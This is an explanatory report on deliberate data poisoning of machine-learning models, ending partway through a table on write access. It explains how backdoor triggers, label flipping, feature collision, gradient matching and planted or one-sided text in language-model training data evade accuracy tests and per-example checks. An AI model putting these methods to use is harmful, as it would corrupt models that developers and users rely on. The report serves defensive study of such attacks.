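# Dataset contamination: how malicious edits teach models wrong features, and how to catch them before training

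## What dataset contamination is

Dataset contamination is the deliberate alteration of collected data before a model is trained on it. The attacker wants the model to learn something that serves them, or to fail once other people rely on it. Because a machine-learning model learns its behaviour from data, altering the data can change that behaviour without any change to the program code. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy of attacks from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), dates the first known attack of this kind to 2006, when Perdisci and colleagues fed false regularities in network traffic to a system that generated signatures for computer worms.

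In *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks*, Alber, Yang and colleagues (2025) simulated an attack on The Pile, a large public collection of text for training language models. They added false medical statements about certain concepts and kept other concepts as controls. According to NYU Langone, a New York medical centre, corrupting as little as 0.001 per cent of the training data led to a significantly greater risk of medical harm. Yet the corrupted models scored as well as clean ones on the benchmarks that researchers ordinarily use to compare medical language models, so a developer who didn't know the text had been corrupted would have had no obvious reason to look further.

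### Examples, labels and features

The parts of a dataset are easier to see in a simpler system, such as one that recognises road signs in photographs. Each photograph is an example, and the answer attached to it ("stop", "speed limit 50") is its label. A feature is a property of the example that the model uses to make its prediction, such as a red area or an eight-sided outline. In a table of loan applicants, each column can be a feature, whereas an image network forms its own features during training.

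Google's *Secure AI Development Primer* describes a model as a collection of weights, the numbers that determine how much each feature influences the output. Training adjusts the weights until the model's predictions closely match the labels. A model can also match the labels by memorising the examples, so developers usually split the labelled examples at random. They train the model on the larger part, the training set, and hold back the rest as a test set. Accuracy is the share of test examples for which the model's answer matches the label.

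Language models need no human labels for pretraining, their first, large round of training. The training program hides part of a text and has the model predict it, so the hidden part serves as the label. In the medical case, each false sentence was therefore both example and label.

### From collection to training

Developers first collect data by downloading web pages, reusing existing datasets, or recording from cameras and other sensors. Anyone who can influence those sources can plant false material in them, and anyone who handles the incoming files can change them. Luqman, Mahesh and Chattopadhyay (2024) point out in *Privacy and Security Implications of Cloud-Based AI Services* that an alteration at this step carries through all the later ones.

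Developers then clean the data. They drop duplicates, deal with missing values, remove what looks like noise and convert everything to one format, for instance when two weather datasets use different units of temperature. An attacker who controls this step can mislead the model without adding any records, for example by throwing out valid ones as though they were noise. Changing a single conversion rule alters every record it is applied to.

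During labelling, when people or programs attach the answers, an attacker can attach wrong ones. Luqman and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car whose model learns a false picture of its surroundings because someone altered the labels on its camera images. Sometimes the attacker cannot change the labels. Vassilev and colleagues describe malware detection, where an attacker can submit files to a shared threat-intelligence platform but can alter only their content, because antivirus signatures or other outside methods supply the labels. *SAGE* (2026), a proposal for cleaning poisoned training data, distinguishes label-flipping attacks from these clean-label attacks and rates the latter as stealthier because each altered example still matches its label. Many teams also select and transform features before training, which gives an attacker a chance to bias the data towards particular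 features.

The finished dataset then sits in storage, often for a long time and often where several teams can reach it. Google warns that anyone with a leaked credential can modify the stored data and so affect every model that trains on them. Finally, the training system reads the data, usually from a copy kept near the machines for speed. An attacker can swap or edit that copy after the developers have approved the original. Google also warns that a training program with more access than it needs could silently change data or write into the store that other models will later learn from. Tampering with the learning process itself (its data order, updates or weights) is a different attack, known in this report as interference during training.

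Attackers can also act before any of these steps, so Google divides data poisoning into direct and indirect. Direct poisoning changes the dataset itself. Google's example is an insider who mislabels some images for an abuse-detection model so that it handles certain kinds of abuse differently. Indirect poisoning changes a source before anyone collects from it, for example by posting misinformation on social media or hiding text in a web page. Comparing the dataset with a clean earlier copy, if one was kept, would expose a direct edit, but indirect poisoning is already in the collector's first copy, so comparing copies won't reveal it.

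### Other things that go by the same name

Much of the literature uses "contamination" for accidents. Hernandez-Orallo, Martinez-Plumed and colleagues, in *Data Poisoning*, an entry in a handbook on trustworthy AI, write that contamination is usually more accidental than intentional. In their example, developers train a language model on text that includes the questions they later use to evaluate it, which makes the evaluation too optimistic. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang (2026), in *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities*, likewise list "benchmark contamination" separately from data poisoning. Leaked test questions make the score unreliable, but the model itself may be sound, and testing it on fresh questions would show how good it is.

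Accidental errors, such as a misread image, a bug that shifts a column or a corrupted file, also affect the model. Google says that accidental mislabelling and faulty automatic labelling effectively become a form of data poisoning, since they too can harm the trained model. That is a fair description of the effect, but an attacker can find out which checks a developer runs and shape the edits to pass them. A check that catches most accidental errors may therefore catch few malicious edits, so this report counts only deliberate edits as dataset contamination.

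Dataset contamination is data poisoning that happens while the data are still a collection somebody could inspect. Data poisoning is the wider term, covering any deliberate alteration, at any stage, of the data a model learns from. It includes cases where there is no finished dataset to examine beforehand. For example, Microsoft's chatbot Tay, released on Twitter in 2016, updated itself from its conversations with users, and Microsoft took it down within a day after users had poisoned it. People can also deliberately reward wrong answers when a company collects user ratings to improve a model already in service. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang warn that "poisoning" alone is too vague, because an attacker may alter pretraining data, a store of documents that the model consults, or even a monitoring log.

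### What the attacker wants

Some attackers want to make a model worse at its job overall. Vassilev and colleagues call this availability poisoning, and other researchers call it indiscriminate or untargeted poisoning. In an early example from 2008, Nelson and colleagues wrote spam containing long runs of words from legitimate mail. A filter trained on these messages learned to associate those ordinary words with spam and blocked more of the mail its users wanted. With enough such errors, people stop using the filter.

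Other attackers want a wrong answer on particular inputs and no change anywhere else, which is called targeted poisoning. *Wild Patterns Reloaded* (2022), a survey of attacks on training data, gives the example of a road sign system that still classifies most clean images correctly but misreads one stop sign the attacker has picked, even though nobody has tampered with the sign. The target can also be a whole group of inputs that share some features, which Vassilev and colleagues call subpopulation poisoning. The medical models come closest to that case, since the falsehoods concerned chosen subjects rather than a single question. The success of targeted poisoning varies from target to target, and *Are Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks as Effective as We Think?* (2025) argues that published success rates hide this variation because researchers average them over randomly selected test examples.

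A backdoor is learned behaviour that appears only when a particular signal, the trigger, is in the input. Vassilev and colleagues credit the first backdoor planted through training data to Gu and colleagues' 2017 BadNets attack. It put a small patch on some training images and changed their labels to a class the attacker chose. The classifier learned to connect the patch with that class, so it assigned any image with the patch to that class. A trigger can look ordinary. Wenger and colleagues used sunglasses and earrings as triggers against facial recognition, and Hernandez-Orallo and colleagues imagine a vision system that fails to identify anyone whose clothing carries a certain printed symbol.

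Backdoors and targeted errors suit different attackers. Someone who plants a backdoor must also get the trigger into the input when the model is in use. According to Vassilev and colleagues, backdoor attacks are the only ones in the literature that require control of data both in training and in use. The trigger then works even on inputs the attacker had never seen when making the edit. A targeted error needs no access after training, but the attacker has to choose the inputs in advance.

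### Why an accuracy test does not reveal it

Availability poisoning usually shows up in ordinary test accuracy figures. *Poison Frogs! Targeted Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks* (2018) cites earlier work in which an attacker who could modify 3 per cent of the training set reduced test accuracy by 11 per cent, even against strong defences. A developer who knows roughly what accuracy to expect would notice a drop that large and look for the cause.

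A targeted error is hard to notice because it barely changes a model's overall accuracy. Suppose the road-sign model classifies 9,500 of 10,000 test photographs correctly, an accuracy of 95 per cent. If the attacker's stop sign is one of those 9,500 and the model now misreads it, accuracy falls to 94.99 per cent. Retraining the same network on the same clean data will usually change accuracy by more than that. Most likely the sign isn't in the test set at all, and the error doesn't affect measured accuracy.

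The attacker doesn't have to rely on luck here, because good accuracy is part of what the attack aims for. *Wild Patterns Reloaded* sets the problem out formally. Write D for the clean training data, P for the examples that the attacker alters, δ for the alteration, V for a set of ordinary examples and T for the targets, each with the answer the attacker wants. In simplified form, the attacker looks for the δ that minimises

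L(V, θ) + L(T, θ), where θ are the weights that result from training on D together with P + δ.

L is the loss, a measure of how far the model's predictions are from the given answers. A low second term means the model gives the attacker's answers on the targets. A low first term means it still does well on everything else, which is what an accuracy test measures. A good test score is therefore weak evidence that the data is free of this kind of edit, because the attacker has been working to produce that score. *Machine Learning Security against Data Poisoning* (2022) also concludes that good performance on benign data makes it hard to tell whether a model is poisoned.

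A test set that represents normal operation well will contain few or no examples of a backdoor's trigger. According to NIST's glossary, the trigger must be rare in normal operation for the backdoor to succeed, because otherwise it would disrupt the system's work and make users suspicious.

Randomly splitting a contaminated dataset into training and test sets can slightly raise a backdoored model's test score. Suppose 1,000 images in a collection of a million carry both a trigger and a false label, and a random tenth of the collection is held back for testing. About 100 of the altered images will land in the test set with their false labels. A model that has learned the backdoor will give those same false labels, and the test will count them as correct. A separate test set from a source the attacker could not reach avoids this problem, though it still won't contain the trigger.

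A test can also miss contamination even when it covers the right subject. In Alber and colleagues' study, models that had learned medical falsehoods scored as well as clean models on medical benchmarks. To catch a targeted error or a backdoor by testing, a developer would have to include the input or signal that the attacker chose, and can't tell from the accuracy score what that is.

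## How altered examples teach a model wrong features

Training adjusts a model's weights only to match the labels, so the model can learn any feature that helps predict them, even one a person would consider irrelevant. If most wolf photographs in a dataset show snow, for example, the model can learn to label snowy photographs "wolf". An attacker exploits this by editing the dataset to change how often a feature and a label occur together. The edit either creates a correlation that doesn't hold outside the dataset or destroys one that does.

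### A spam filter worked by hand

The simplest spam filters count words. Suppose the training set holds 1,000 spam messages and 1,000 legitimate ones, and the word "lantern" appears in 10 of each. Finding "lantern" in a new message is then no evidence of whether the message is spam.

Now someone inserts "lantern" into 40 more of the legitimate messages. The word then appears in 50 of 1,000 legitimate messages (5 per cent) and 10 of 1,000 spam messages (1 per cent). A filter that counts only the words present will treat "lantern" as 5 to 1 evidence that a message is legitimate.

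Without "lantern", a new message whose other words favour spam by 4 to 1 has a probability of 4/(4 + 1), or 80 per cent, of being spam. With "lantern", the odds fall to 4/5, or 0.8 to 1, and the probability falls to 0.8/(0.8 + 1), or about 44 per cent. If the filter blocks everything above 50 per cent, a spammer who knows about the word can get this message through by adding it.

Messages without "lantern" keep exactly the same score if the filter counts only the words present. If it also counts missing words, their scores change slightly. "Lantern" is now missing from 990 spam messages and 950 legitimate ones, so its absence favours spam by 1.04 to 1. The message that scored 80 per cent now scores 80.6, a change too small to notice in an accuracy test.

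Destroying a correlation works the same way. Suppose "prize" appears in 100 spam messages and 10 legitimate ones, which makes it 10-to-1 evidence of spam. If someone inserts it into 90 more legitimate messages, the word no longer helps the filter tell spam from legitimate mail. A message containing "prize" that had 4-to-1 odds of being spam drops to 0.4 to 1, a 29 per cent probability. This edit took more than twice as many insertions, and it weakens the filter against all spam that mentions prizes, so an accuracy test is more likely to detect it.

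### Signals that people cannot see

In the spam filter, anyone can read the word that does the damage. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, gave a definition of a useful feature that doesn't depend on what people can perceive. For a task with two labels, which they write as y = +1 and y = −1, a feature is any function f that turns an input x into a number. They rescale the numbers so that they average 0 and have a variance of 1. The feature is useful if

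E[y · f(x)] ≥ ρ, for some ρ greater than 0.

E is the average over the data, and ρ measures how useful the feature is. The product y · f(x) is positive whenever the feature and the label have the same sign, so the average is large when they usually agree. A feature that predicts the label perfectly scores 1. If the label "legitimate" is +1, "lantern" scores 0 before the edit and about 0.12 after it. A classifier trained only to reduce its errors will use any feature with a positive score.

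Ilyas and colleagues started with CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. For each photograph, they picked another class at random, changed the pixels very slightly until an ordinary trained classifier put the photograph in that class, and relabelled it to match. To a person, nearly every label in the new dataset would look wrong. Yet a new network trained on it correctly classified 63.3 per cent of unaltered test photographs, compared with 95.3 per cent after training on the original data and 10 per cent for random guessing.

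In a harder version, the wrong label depended on the true class, so the visible content consistently pointed to the wrong answer. The network still reached 43.7 per cent accuracy. It had learned from patterns too faint for a person to see, even though plainly visible ones also predicted the training labels well. Looking at the images in a dataset therefore cannot rule out a signal that training will pick up.

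Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, repeated the experiment and got a similar result. They also found that some invisible changes, which they call adversarial bugs, carry no such signal and fool one trained copy of a network but not other copies trained in the same way. In one test, they applied random flips, crops, small rotations and colour shifts to altered images. Ordinary alterations survived these transformations about 95 per cent of the time, but among images altered to fool only one copy, about 86 per cent returned to their original classification. Training on images altered to fool only one copy also doesn't produce a working classifier, so a change that fools one model won't necessarily teach the next one anything. For contamination, the changes that matter are those that affect independently trained networks in the same way.

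### Changed labels

The simplest edit changes an example's label and leaves its content alone. Zhao, Zhu and colleagues (2025) call this a label modification attack in their survey, *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning*.

An attacker who can change labels in the spam example needs only 8 messages instead of 40. Relabelling 8 of the 10 spam messages that contain "lantern" leaves the word in 2 of 992 spam messages and 18 of 1,008 legitimate ones. The word is now nearly 9-to-1 evidence for "legitimate", and the message that scored 80 per cent falls to about 31. Each relabelled message counts twice because it removes an example of "lantern" from the spam messages and adds one to the legitimate messages.

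Wrong labels do much less harm if they fall at random. Berghoff, Neu and von Twickel (2020) report in *Vulnerabilities of Connectionist AI Applications* that accidental errors can affect up to 30 per cent of the labels in a dataset, and that too large a share can cripple a model. The spam filter shows why it takes a large share. If someone flips a random tenth of all labels, the counts for "prize" go from 100 spam and 10 legitimate messages to 91 and 19. The word is then 4.8-to-1 evidence of spam instead of 10-to-1, but it still points to spam, as do the other spam words.

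A deliberate attacker can concentrate the changes on inputs they want the model to get wrong. In the extreme case, the attacker adds the exact input they are targeting to the training data, with a false label. *Poison Frogs! Targeted Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks* describes this attack as straightforward, because the network memorises the example and repeats the false label when given the same input later. *Wild Patterns Reloaded* describes label flipping that targets a whole subpopulation.

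Damage is easier to find when it affects a larger group of examples. *BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017) discusses an experiment by Shen and colleagues in which many users contributed to one shared model. An attacker who poisoned 10 per cent of the training data made the model misclassify a chosen class 99 per cent of the time. Gu's team expected a validation set, held back to check the model, to expose such a large error.

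An attacker can plant a backdoor by changing only the labels. Zhao and colleagues cite a method called FLIP, which does this by trajectory matching. Roughly, it looks for false labels that push the weights along the path they would have taken if the training images had contained the trigger. Searching the images for a trigger would find nothing, because none of them contains it.

### Inserted triggers

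A backdoor usually combines a changed input with a changed label. Gu and colleagues start from the ordinary goal of training, which is to find the weights

Θ* = argmin Σ L(F_Θ(xᵢ), zᵢ).

F_Θ is the network with weights Θ, xᵢ is the i-th training input and zᵢ is its label. L is the loss, and Σ sums it over all the examples. "Argmin" means the Θ that makes this sum smallest, which is called Θ*.

The attacker adds copies of some training images with a small mark and a false label, which adds terms to the training loss. Suppose one copy is a handwritten 1 with a bright dot in the corner and the label "5". Its strokes are evidence for 1, so the network can lower the loss on this image only by giving the dot more influence than the strokes. This doesn't raise the loss on clean images if they never have a dot there. The researchers checked the original images and found that the corner was always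 dark.

The researchers tested all 90 ways of turning one digit into another. The error rate on clean images rose by at most 0.17 percentage points, and the network gave the false answer for more than 99.9 per cent of marked images. They then used photographs of US traffic signs, with a sticker about the size of a Post-it note as the trigger. A network backdoored with a yellow square averaged 89.3 per cent accuracy on clean signs, against 90.0 per cent for a clean network, and classified 90.3 per cent of stickered stop signs as speed limits. When the researchers photographed a stop sign near their office with a real yellow note on it, the network classified it as a speed-limit sign with 95 per cent confidence.

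In a traffic sign network, three groups of neurons in a late layer became active only when the sticker was in the picture. The network had learned to detect the sticker much as it might have learned to detect red edges. Those neurons still responded to the sticker after the researchers retrained the last layers on clean Swedish signs. The retrained network was 74.9 per cent accurate on clean Swedish signs and 61.6 per cent accurate on signs with the sticker. The sticker lowered a clean network's accuracy by only 2.5 points.

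The researchers, however, assumed the attacker was a dishonest company that trains the model for a customer and can change any part of training. For some of the digit attacks, they had to adjust the training settings before the network would learn the false labels. Someone who can only edit a dataset can't change those settings, so these success rates may be too high for such an attacker.

### Altered examples with correct labels

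If an image with an added trigger keeps its true label, the network doesn't need to learn the trigger. For example, if a photograph of a dog has a mark on it and the label "dog", the network can predict the label from the dog alone. *Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues, 2026) reports that Turner and colleagues dealt with this in 2019 by weakening the natural features, which made the trigger easier to learn than those features.

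Feature collision gets a targeted error out of correct labels without any trigger. A network's last-but-one layer turns each input into a list of numbers, and the last layer draws a boundary between classes in the space of those lists. Researchers call it feature space. Write h(x) for the list that the network computes from image x. *Poison Frogs!* gives the altered image p as

p = argmin ‖h(x) − h(t)‖² + β‖x − b‖².

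Here t is the target, the image the attacker wants the model to get wrong, and b is an ordinary image from the class the attacker wants it mistaken for. The bars measure distance, and the search runs over all possible images x. The first term is small when x is close to the target in feature space, and the second is small when x looks like b to a person. β sets how much weight the second term gets. The resulting image might look like a dog to the person who labels it but be close to a particular fish in feature space. When the network learns that this image is a dog, its boundary shifts to put the image on the dog side, and the fish ends up on that side too.

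The attack worked best when the researchers trained only a network's last layer and kept the earlier ones fixed, a common way to adapt an existing model with little computation. In all 1,099 trials on a dog-or-fish classifier, one altered image was enough for the attack to succeed. Overall accuracy fell by an average of 0.2 points from 99.5 per cent, and the boundary between the two classes rotated by an average of 23 degrees. But the last layer had 2,048 weights and only 1,801 images to learn from, so it was certain to fit every training image, including the altered one. The researchers warn that 100 per cent success isn't generally possible in this setting.

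When training adjusts all the layers, the boundary hardly moves. Instead, the early layers change so that the altered dog lands among the other dogs again, while the fish stays where it was. *Machine Learning Security against Data Poisoning* concludes that the attack then fails. The *Poison Frogs!* experiments partly got around this by using about 50 altered images for each target and making a further change to the images, with success rates of up to 60 per cent. According to *Transferable Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Deep Neural Nets* (2019), the method is reliable when the attacker knows the model's internals, but a network with different early layers may put the same two images far apart.

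Several altered images can also surround the target in feature space instead of sharing its position. *Deep k-NN Defense against Clean-label Data Poisoning Attacks* (2019) describes pictures of frogs placed around one picture of an airplane. The model's boundary for frogs expands to include all of these pictures, and the airplane falls inside it too.

Other attacks target the training process as a whole. They pursue the attacker's goal from the previous section, in which the edits affect the outcome only through the weights that training produces, so one minimisation is nested inside another. Solving this exactly would require training a model to completion for every candidate edit, so *Concealed Data Poisoning Attacks on NLP Models* (Wallace, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) looks only one training step ahead.

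That single step shows how a correctly labelled example can teach a wrong answer about something else. A gradient is the direction in which a small change of the weights raises a loss fastest, and training moves the weights the opposite way. Let g_p be the gradient from the altered examples with their correct labels, g_t the gradient from the target with the wrong answer, and η the size of the step. After one step on the altered examples, the loss on the target's wrong answer changes by about

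−η (g_t · g_p).

When the two gradients point in similar directions, their dot product g_t · g_p is positive, and every step that teaches the network the correct labels also moves it towards the attacker's answer. Attacks that look for examples with this property are called gradient matching or gradient alignment. The altered examples don't need to resemble the target in pixels or in feature space.

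*MetaPoison* (2020) describes a related image attack that optimizes the nested goal directly. In its feature-space plots, the altered images didn't collide with the target. Instead, the network's layers pushed the target towards the wrong class during fine-tuning.

### Easy shortcuts

An attacker can also leave every label correct but add patterns that make the labels too easy to predict. Suppose every cat photograph in a dataset carries one faint pattern and every dog photograph carries another. The network learns the two patterns and its loss drops to almost zero, which leaves little training signal for learning what cats and dogs look like. It then fails on ordinary photographs, which lack the added patterns.

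The technique called unlearnable examples works on this principle, and its purpose is to protect photographs that people don't want companies to train on. It adds a small change δᵢ to each image xᵢ, and looks for changes that achieve

min over θ, min over δ, of Σ L(F_θ(xᵢ + δᵢ), yᵢ), with every δᵢ too small to notice.

F_θ is a network with weights θ, yᵢ is the image's correct label and L is the loss. This technique chooses δᵢ, the change to the image, to lower the loss, whereas an attack on a finished model would choose it to raise the loss. The label is therefore already easy to predict when the developer receives the image.

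*Adversarial Examples Make Strong Poisons* (2021) took the opposite approach, using the kind of small change that makes a finished model give a wrong answer. Models trained only on such pictures could not correctly classify even the original versions of their own training images. Random noise didn't cause this failure, so the disturbance alone doesn't explain it. The proposed explanation is that the changes insert invisible features of another class, which the network learns to associate with the label of the visible picture, much as if someone had mislabelled the data. Ilyas and colleagues did the reverse in their CIFAR-10 experiment, where they changed the labels to match the invisible features and got a classifier that worked on normal pictures.

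Shortcut attacks are hard to carry out. The models that failed were trained only on altered images, and they would probably still have learned something about the real classes if a fair share of the images had been clean. The damage is also easy to detect, because accuracy on clean test images collapses.

Nightshade, a tool that University of Chicago researchers built for artists, aims more narrowly at image generators. It changes a picture so that a person still sees, for example, a dog that matches its caption, while the generator's internal representation resembles that of a cat. A generator trained on enough of these pictures learns to draw cats when someone asks for dogs. The method is closer to feature collision than to the faint patterns above. It benefits from the small share of images in a large collection that show any one subject.

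### Why a backdoor is a feature like any other

In every case so far, the network used a property of the input that predicted the label, as it does with clean data. Gu and colleagues noted in 2017 that neural networks are normally used to recognise some property of an input and treat such inputs specially. *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* (Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues, 2023) extends this point to detection and argues that nobody can tell a trigger from a natural feature without some knowledge of how clean data look.

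To show that a trigger can look natural, researchers pasted computer-generated hats onto pictures of cats in ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, without changing the labels. A network trained on the altered collection was more likely to predict "cat" when they added a hat to a picture of something else. A collection in which many cats happen to wear hats could teach a network the same association without an attacker.

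Some triggers work even though nobody planted them. Adding a tennis ball to a photograph pushes an ordinary ImageNet classifier towards the answer "tennis ball", and in a separate study, adding antlers made a CIFAR-10 classifier more likely to answer "deer". An attacker can use such triggers without touching the training data.

A method that separates planted features from natural ones has to assume something about one or the other, and Khaddaj and colleagues show how each common assumption can fail. A method may assume that the trigger is small, but a trigger can be a larger object, such as a hat. It may assume that the altered examples hurt accuracy on clean data, but correctly labelled edits need not do so. It may also assume that features shared by many examples are enough for good accuracy, but real datasets contain valuable features that appear in only a few examples.

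Their own assumption is that the trigger is the strongest feature in the dataset. To define strength, they write g(k) for a model's average output on examples with a feature, when exactly k examples with that feature were in its training set. The output here is the margin by which the model favours the example's label. The strength of the feature at k is

s(k) = g(k + 1) − g(k),

which is how much one more example helps. To estimate it, they put a red square on 1 per cent of the CIFAR-10 training images, gave those images a single label, and trained 100,000 models on random halves of the collection. An attacker who wants a large effect from few edits needs a strong feature, which is the best reason to accept the assumption. They add that if some other feature is stronger than the planted one, it would make a better backdoor, so a defender has no reason to look for the planted one first.

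The general claim holds for a defender who knows nothing beyond the data, but most defenders know more than that. Anyone who knows what photographs look like would find it odd that a red square always comes with the same label. The researchers say even the hat pictures were only somewhat realistic, though they expect better editing to fix that. The claim also covers only what the examples contain. If a pasted hat and a hat the cat was really wearing were identical in every pixel, a defender could still tell them apart using a record of where each picture came from.

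A wrong guess can remove useful clean data. In the researchers' example, adding a few pictures of a rare dog breed quickly improves accuracy on that breed. By their measure the breed is also a strong feature, so a defender who deletes the examples with the strongest feature from an untouched dataset may delete the only pictures of the breed.

### False and one-sided text

A language model learns to predict the next word, and its loss is lowest when the probability it gives each possible continuation matches that continuation's frequency in the training text. Suppose nine passages give the right storage temperature for a vaccine and one gives a wrong figure. A model that matched the data would give the right figure a probability of 90 per cent. If someone adds nine more passages with the wrong figure, ten of the nineteen passages are wrong, and the model would give the wrong figure a probability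 of 53 per cent.

Training compares the model's predictions with text, not with facts about the vaccine, so the model learns from a false sentence the same way it learns from a true one. Real models don't literally count sentences, because they also draw on related passages and differences in wording, but false sentences still shift their predictions toward the false claim. The falsehoods that Alber and colleagues put into medical training text in 2025 needed no trigger or false label beyond the sentences themselves.

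One-sided text can shift a model without containing any falsehoods, because each opinion may be genuine even if the overall proportion is skewed. Wallace and colleagues tested this by fine-tuning a small language model on about 50,000 Reddit comments, to which they added strongly negative statements about the iPhone. They then had the model continue the words "Apple iPhone" 100 times and judged the results by hand. The model began to produce negative text only after at least 50 insertions. A film-review sentiment classifier was easier to manipulate. Fifty examples containing the attacker's chosen phrase made it label every negative test sentence with that phrase as positive.

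They then replaced words so that the inserted text never mentioned the iPhone, and a search for the name would have found nothing. One inserted sentence described a "George Billboard" as the worst phone of 2011. With 150 sentences of this kind, nearly 20 per cent of the model's continuations about the iPhone were negative. Many of the hidden examples read as nonsense, and a person who saw them might well remove them, but often nobody reads text collected from the web at this scale.

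The researchers found that making a model translate the German for "iced coffee" as "hot coffee" was much harder than their other tasks. They suggest that each phrase has close to one right translation, so the attacker has to break a strong existing link.

Training text can also change a model's answers on subjects the text never mentions. Betley and colleagues reported in 2025 that fine-tuning GPT-4.1 on obsolete American bird names from Audubon's *Birds of America* (1838) made it answer general questions like someone from the 19th century. A fact-checker would find nothing false in the list. They saw a much weaker effect in open-weight models, and later work found a way to strengthen it.

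### Edits that act together

Checking each example separately assumes that harmful examples do harm by themselves. The frogs around the airplane break that assumption, since each one moves the boundary only a little. Edits that are harmless alone but harmful together could naturally be called "conjunctive poisoning", but *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (Arif, Lou and Zheng, 2026) uses the term for two deployment files that act together while the training data stay unchanged.

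The partner can even be clean data. Clarke and colleagues took Qwen3-8B, a small language model whose weights anyone can download, and told one copy to answer only in German. They had it continue lists of numbers for a user called Michael and kept 5,000 of these lists, none of which contained a German word. Earlier work had shown that a copy of a model can pick up a trait from the output of another copy that has it, even when the text shows no trace of it, but a fresh copy trained on the 5,000 lists never answered in German.

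The researchers then added 100,000 lists that the same model had written for other users, without the German instruction. A copy trained on the mixture answered in German on 72.0 per cent of the test prompts that mentioned Michael, and on none of the others. Longer training doesn't explain the difference, because the same number of steps on the 5,000 lists alone produced no German. Training on twenty times as many of Michael's lists, without the other users' lists, produced German at most 4.0 per cent of the time.

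They explain this with the same arithmetic as the spam filter, applied to two features that always appear together. All of Michael's examples contain both the name and the number-list task, so the data don't determine which one goes with German. Training with a penalty on large changes favours the task, because the task fills most of each example and a small adjustment is enough. Ordinary chat contains no number lists, so the German doesn't appear there. Adding clean lists without the name resolves the ambiguity, because number lists alone then don't go with German, and the name is the only remaining feature that does.

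In a simplified regression model, they write the share of the trait that appears in chat as

L = 1 / (1 + c/n_p + c/(a + q·n_c)).

Here *L* is this share, not a loss. *n_p* is the number of altered examples, and *n_c* is the number of clean ones. *q*, which ranges from 0 to 1, measures how closely the clean tasks resemble the altered ones. The penalty acts like extra examples without the trait, where *a* examples show only the task and *c* show only the trigger, with *a* much smaller than *c*.

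With the researchers' illustrative values of a = 50 and c = 1,500, and with n_p = 5,000, L is about 0.03 with no clean examples and about 0.76 with 100,000 closely matching ones. If q is 0, clean data have no effect. The formula reproduces the general shape of the results, but because the constants are only illustrative, the closeness of 0.76 to the measured 72 per cent is not evidence for the formula.

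The same thing happened with images and ordinary false labels. The researchers took a network that could already read handwritten digits and fine-tuned it on 500 images of the digits 0 to 4 with a white patch and the label "7", along with correctly labelled examples of 5, 6, 8 and 9. When they put the patch on test images of 5, 6, 8 and 9, which had never carried it in training, the network labelled 9.8 per cent of them 7. Adding 9,000 clean images of 0 to 4 to the training data raised this to 60.5 per cent. Adding 9,000 more images of 5, 6, 8 and 9 instead lowered it to 6.2 per cent, so the rise depended on showing the network the altered digits without the patch.

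Old bird names followed the same pattern. With 600 examples in which a user called Michael asked for a bird and got one of 208 obsolete names, at most 10.0 per cent of replies to Michael sounded like the 19th century. After the researchers added 20,000 examples with current bird names, the share rose to 71.9 per cent for Qwen3-8B. An automated judge rated the replies, and the researchers found it lenient.

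Earlier studies had found that clean data either weaken a backdoor or leave its strength unchanged, so this result contradicts a common assumption, at least for fine-tuning. Apart from the digit experiments, though, the tests used only two small language models, and nobody has yet tested the effect in pretraining. The German replies never appeared when training used plain gradient descent instead of the usual, more adaptive algorithm. Enough altered examples could also teach the trait without clean data, which the formula doesn't account for.

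Developers commonly check a suspicious batch by training a trial model on it alone. That model could behave normally even if the same batch would plant a backdoor in a model trained on the full dataset. The attacker wouldn't need to supply the clean examples if the developer's own data were similar enough.

A trigger can also have several parts. Some attackers add examples that pair only part of the trigger with normal behaviour, so that only the full trigger activates the backdoor. Suppose "lantern" appears in 50 legitimate and 50 spam messages, and so does "heron", but 40 of the legitimate messages contain both words and none of the spam does. A filter that weighs each word separately learns nothing from this, but a network that can combine features may learn that the pair means "legitimate". A reviewer who compares single words with labels will find each word evenly split between legitimate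 messages and spam.

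## Who can change a dataset before training

Every edit described so far requires someone with write access, meaning the ability to add, alter or delete records. A developer deciding whether to trust a dataset can therefore ask who had that access at each point between the original source and the training run. The answer also affects the later checks, because data that five colleagues recorded and stored themselves poses a different problem from data written by strangers on millions of websites.

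### Making the list

The simplest way to find out who could have changed a dataset is to start from the files that training will read and trace them back through each earlier copy. For each copy, the developer lists the people, accounts and programs that could have written to it while it existed. Current permission settings aren't enough for this, because an engineer who left in March could have altered a file in February and would no longer be listed.

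Permission settings also don't show who can change the data indirectly. A cleaning script runs with the permissions of some account, so anyone who can edit the script can change the data, even without access to the storage system. An administrator who can reset that account's password can do the same.

*Threat Modeling for AI* (Sanchez Vicarte, Spoczynski and Elsaid, 2025) distinguishes four levels of write access. Someone with arbitrary access can change any part of the data. Someone with limited access can change only a portion of it, or has to keep the edits subtle enough to pass an inspection. Someone with influence can affect the data indirectly, through something it depends on. Someone who can contribute can add data but can't read the rest.

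The grade depends on whether it covers a single source or the whole dataset. In one example, a dataset combines material from two sources. The attacker controls one, but people inspect its material during labelling, so the attacker can make only limited changes to it. The attacker cannot see the other source. Over the combined dataset, the attacker can therefore only contribute.

Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues call this grade uniquely prevalent and devastating for AI, even though it sounds weak. The model trains on every example in the dataset, so an added example can change it even if whoever wrote that example never saw the others. Altering 40 messages was enough to change what the spam filter learned about the word "lantern".

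The table lists who usually has write access to a dataset that a developer gathers from outside sources, has labelled and then stores. The grades apply to the whole dataset.

| Step | Who can write to the data | Usual grade | What to find out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source websites | The site's owner, anyone who has since acquired its domain name, anyone who has broken into it | Contribute | Has the site changed hands since someone chose it? |
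| Public sites | Anyone who can post or edit, and the moderators who remove or restore text | Contribute | How long does a bad edit stay up, and when does the collector copy the page? |
| Cameras and other sensors | People who can reach the scene, the device or its local storage | Limited changes | Who handles the recordings before they reach the central store? |
| Download | Staff who run the downloader, the authors of that tool, anyone who can alter unencrypted traffic | Limited to arbitrary changes | Does anything compare the download with what the publisher saw? |
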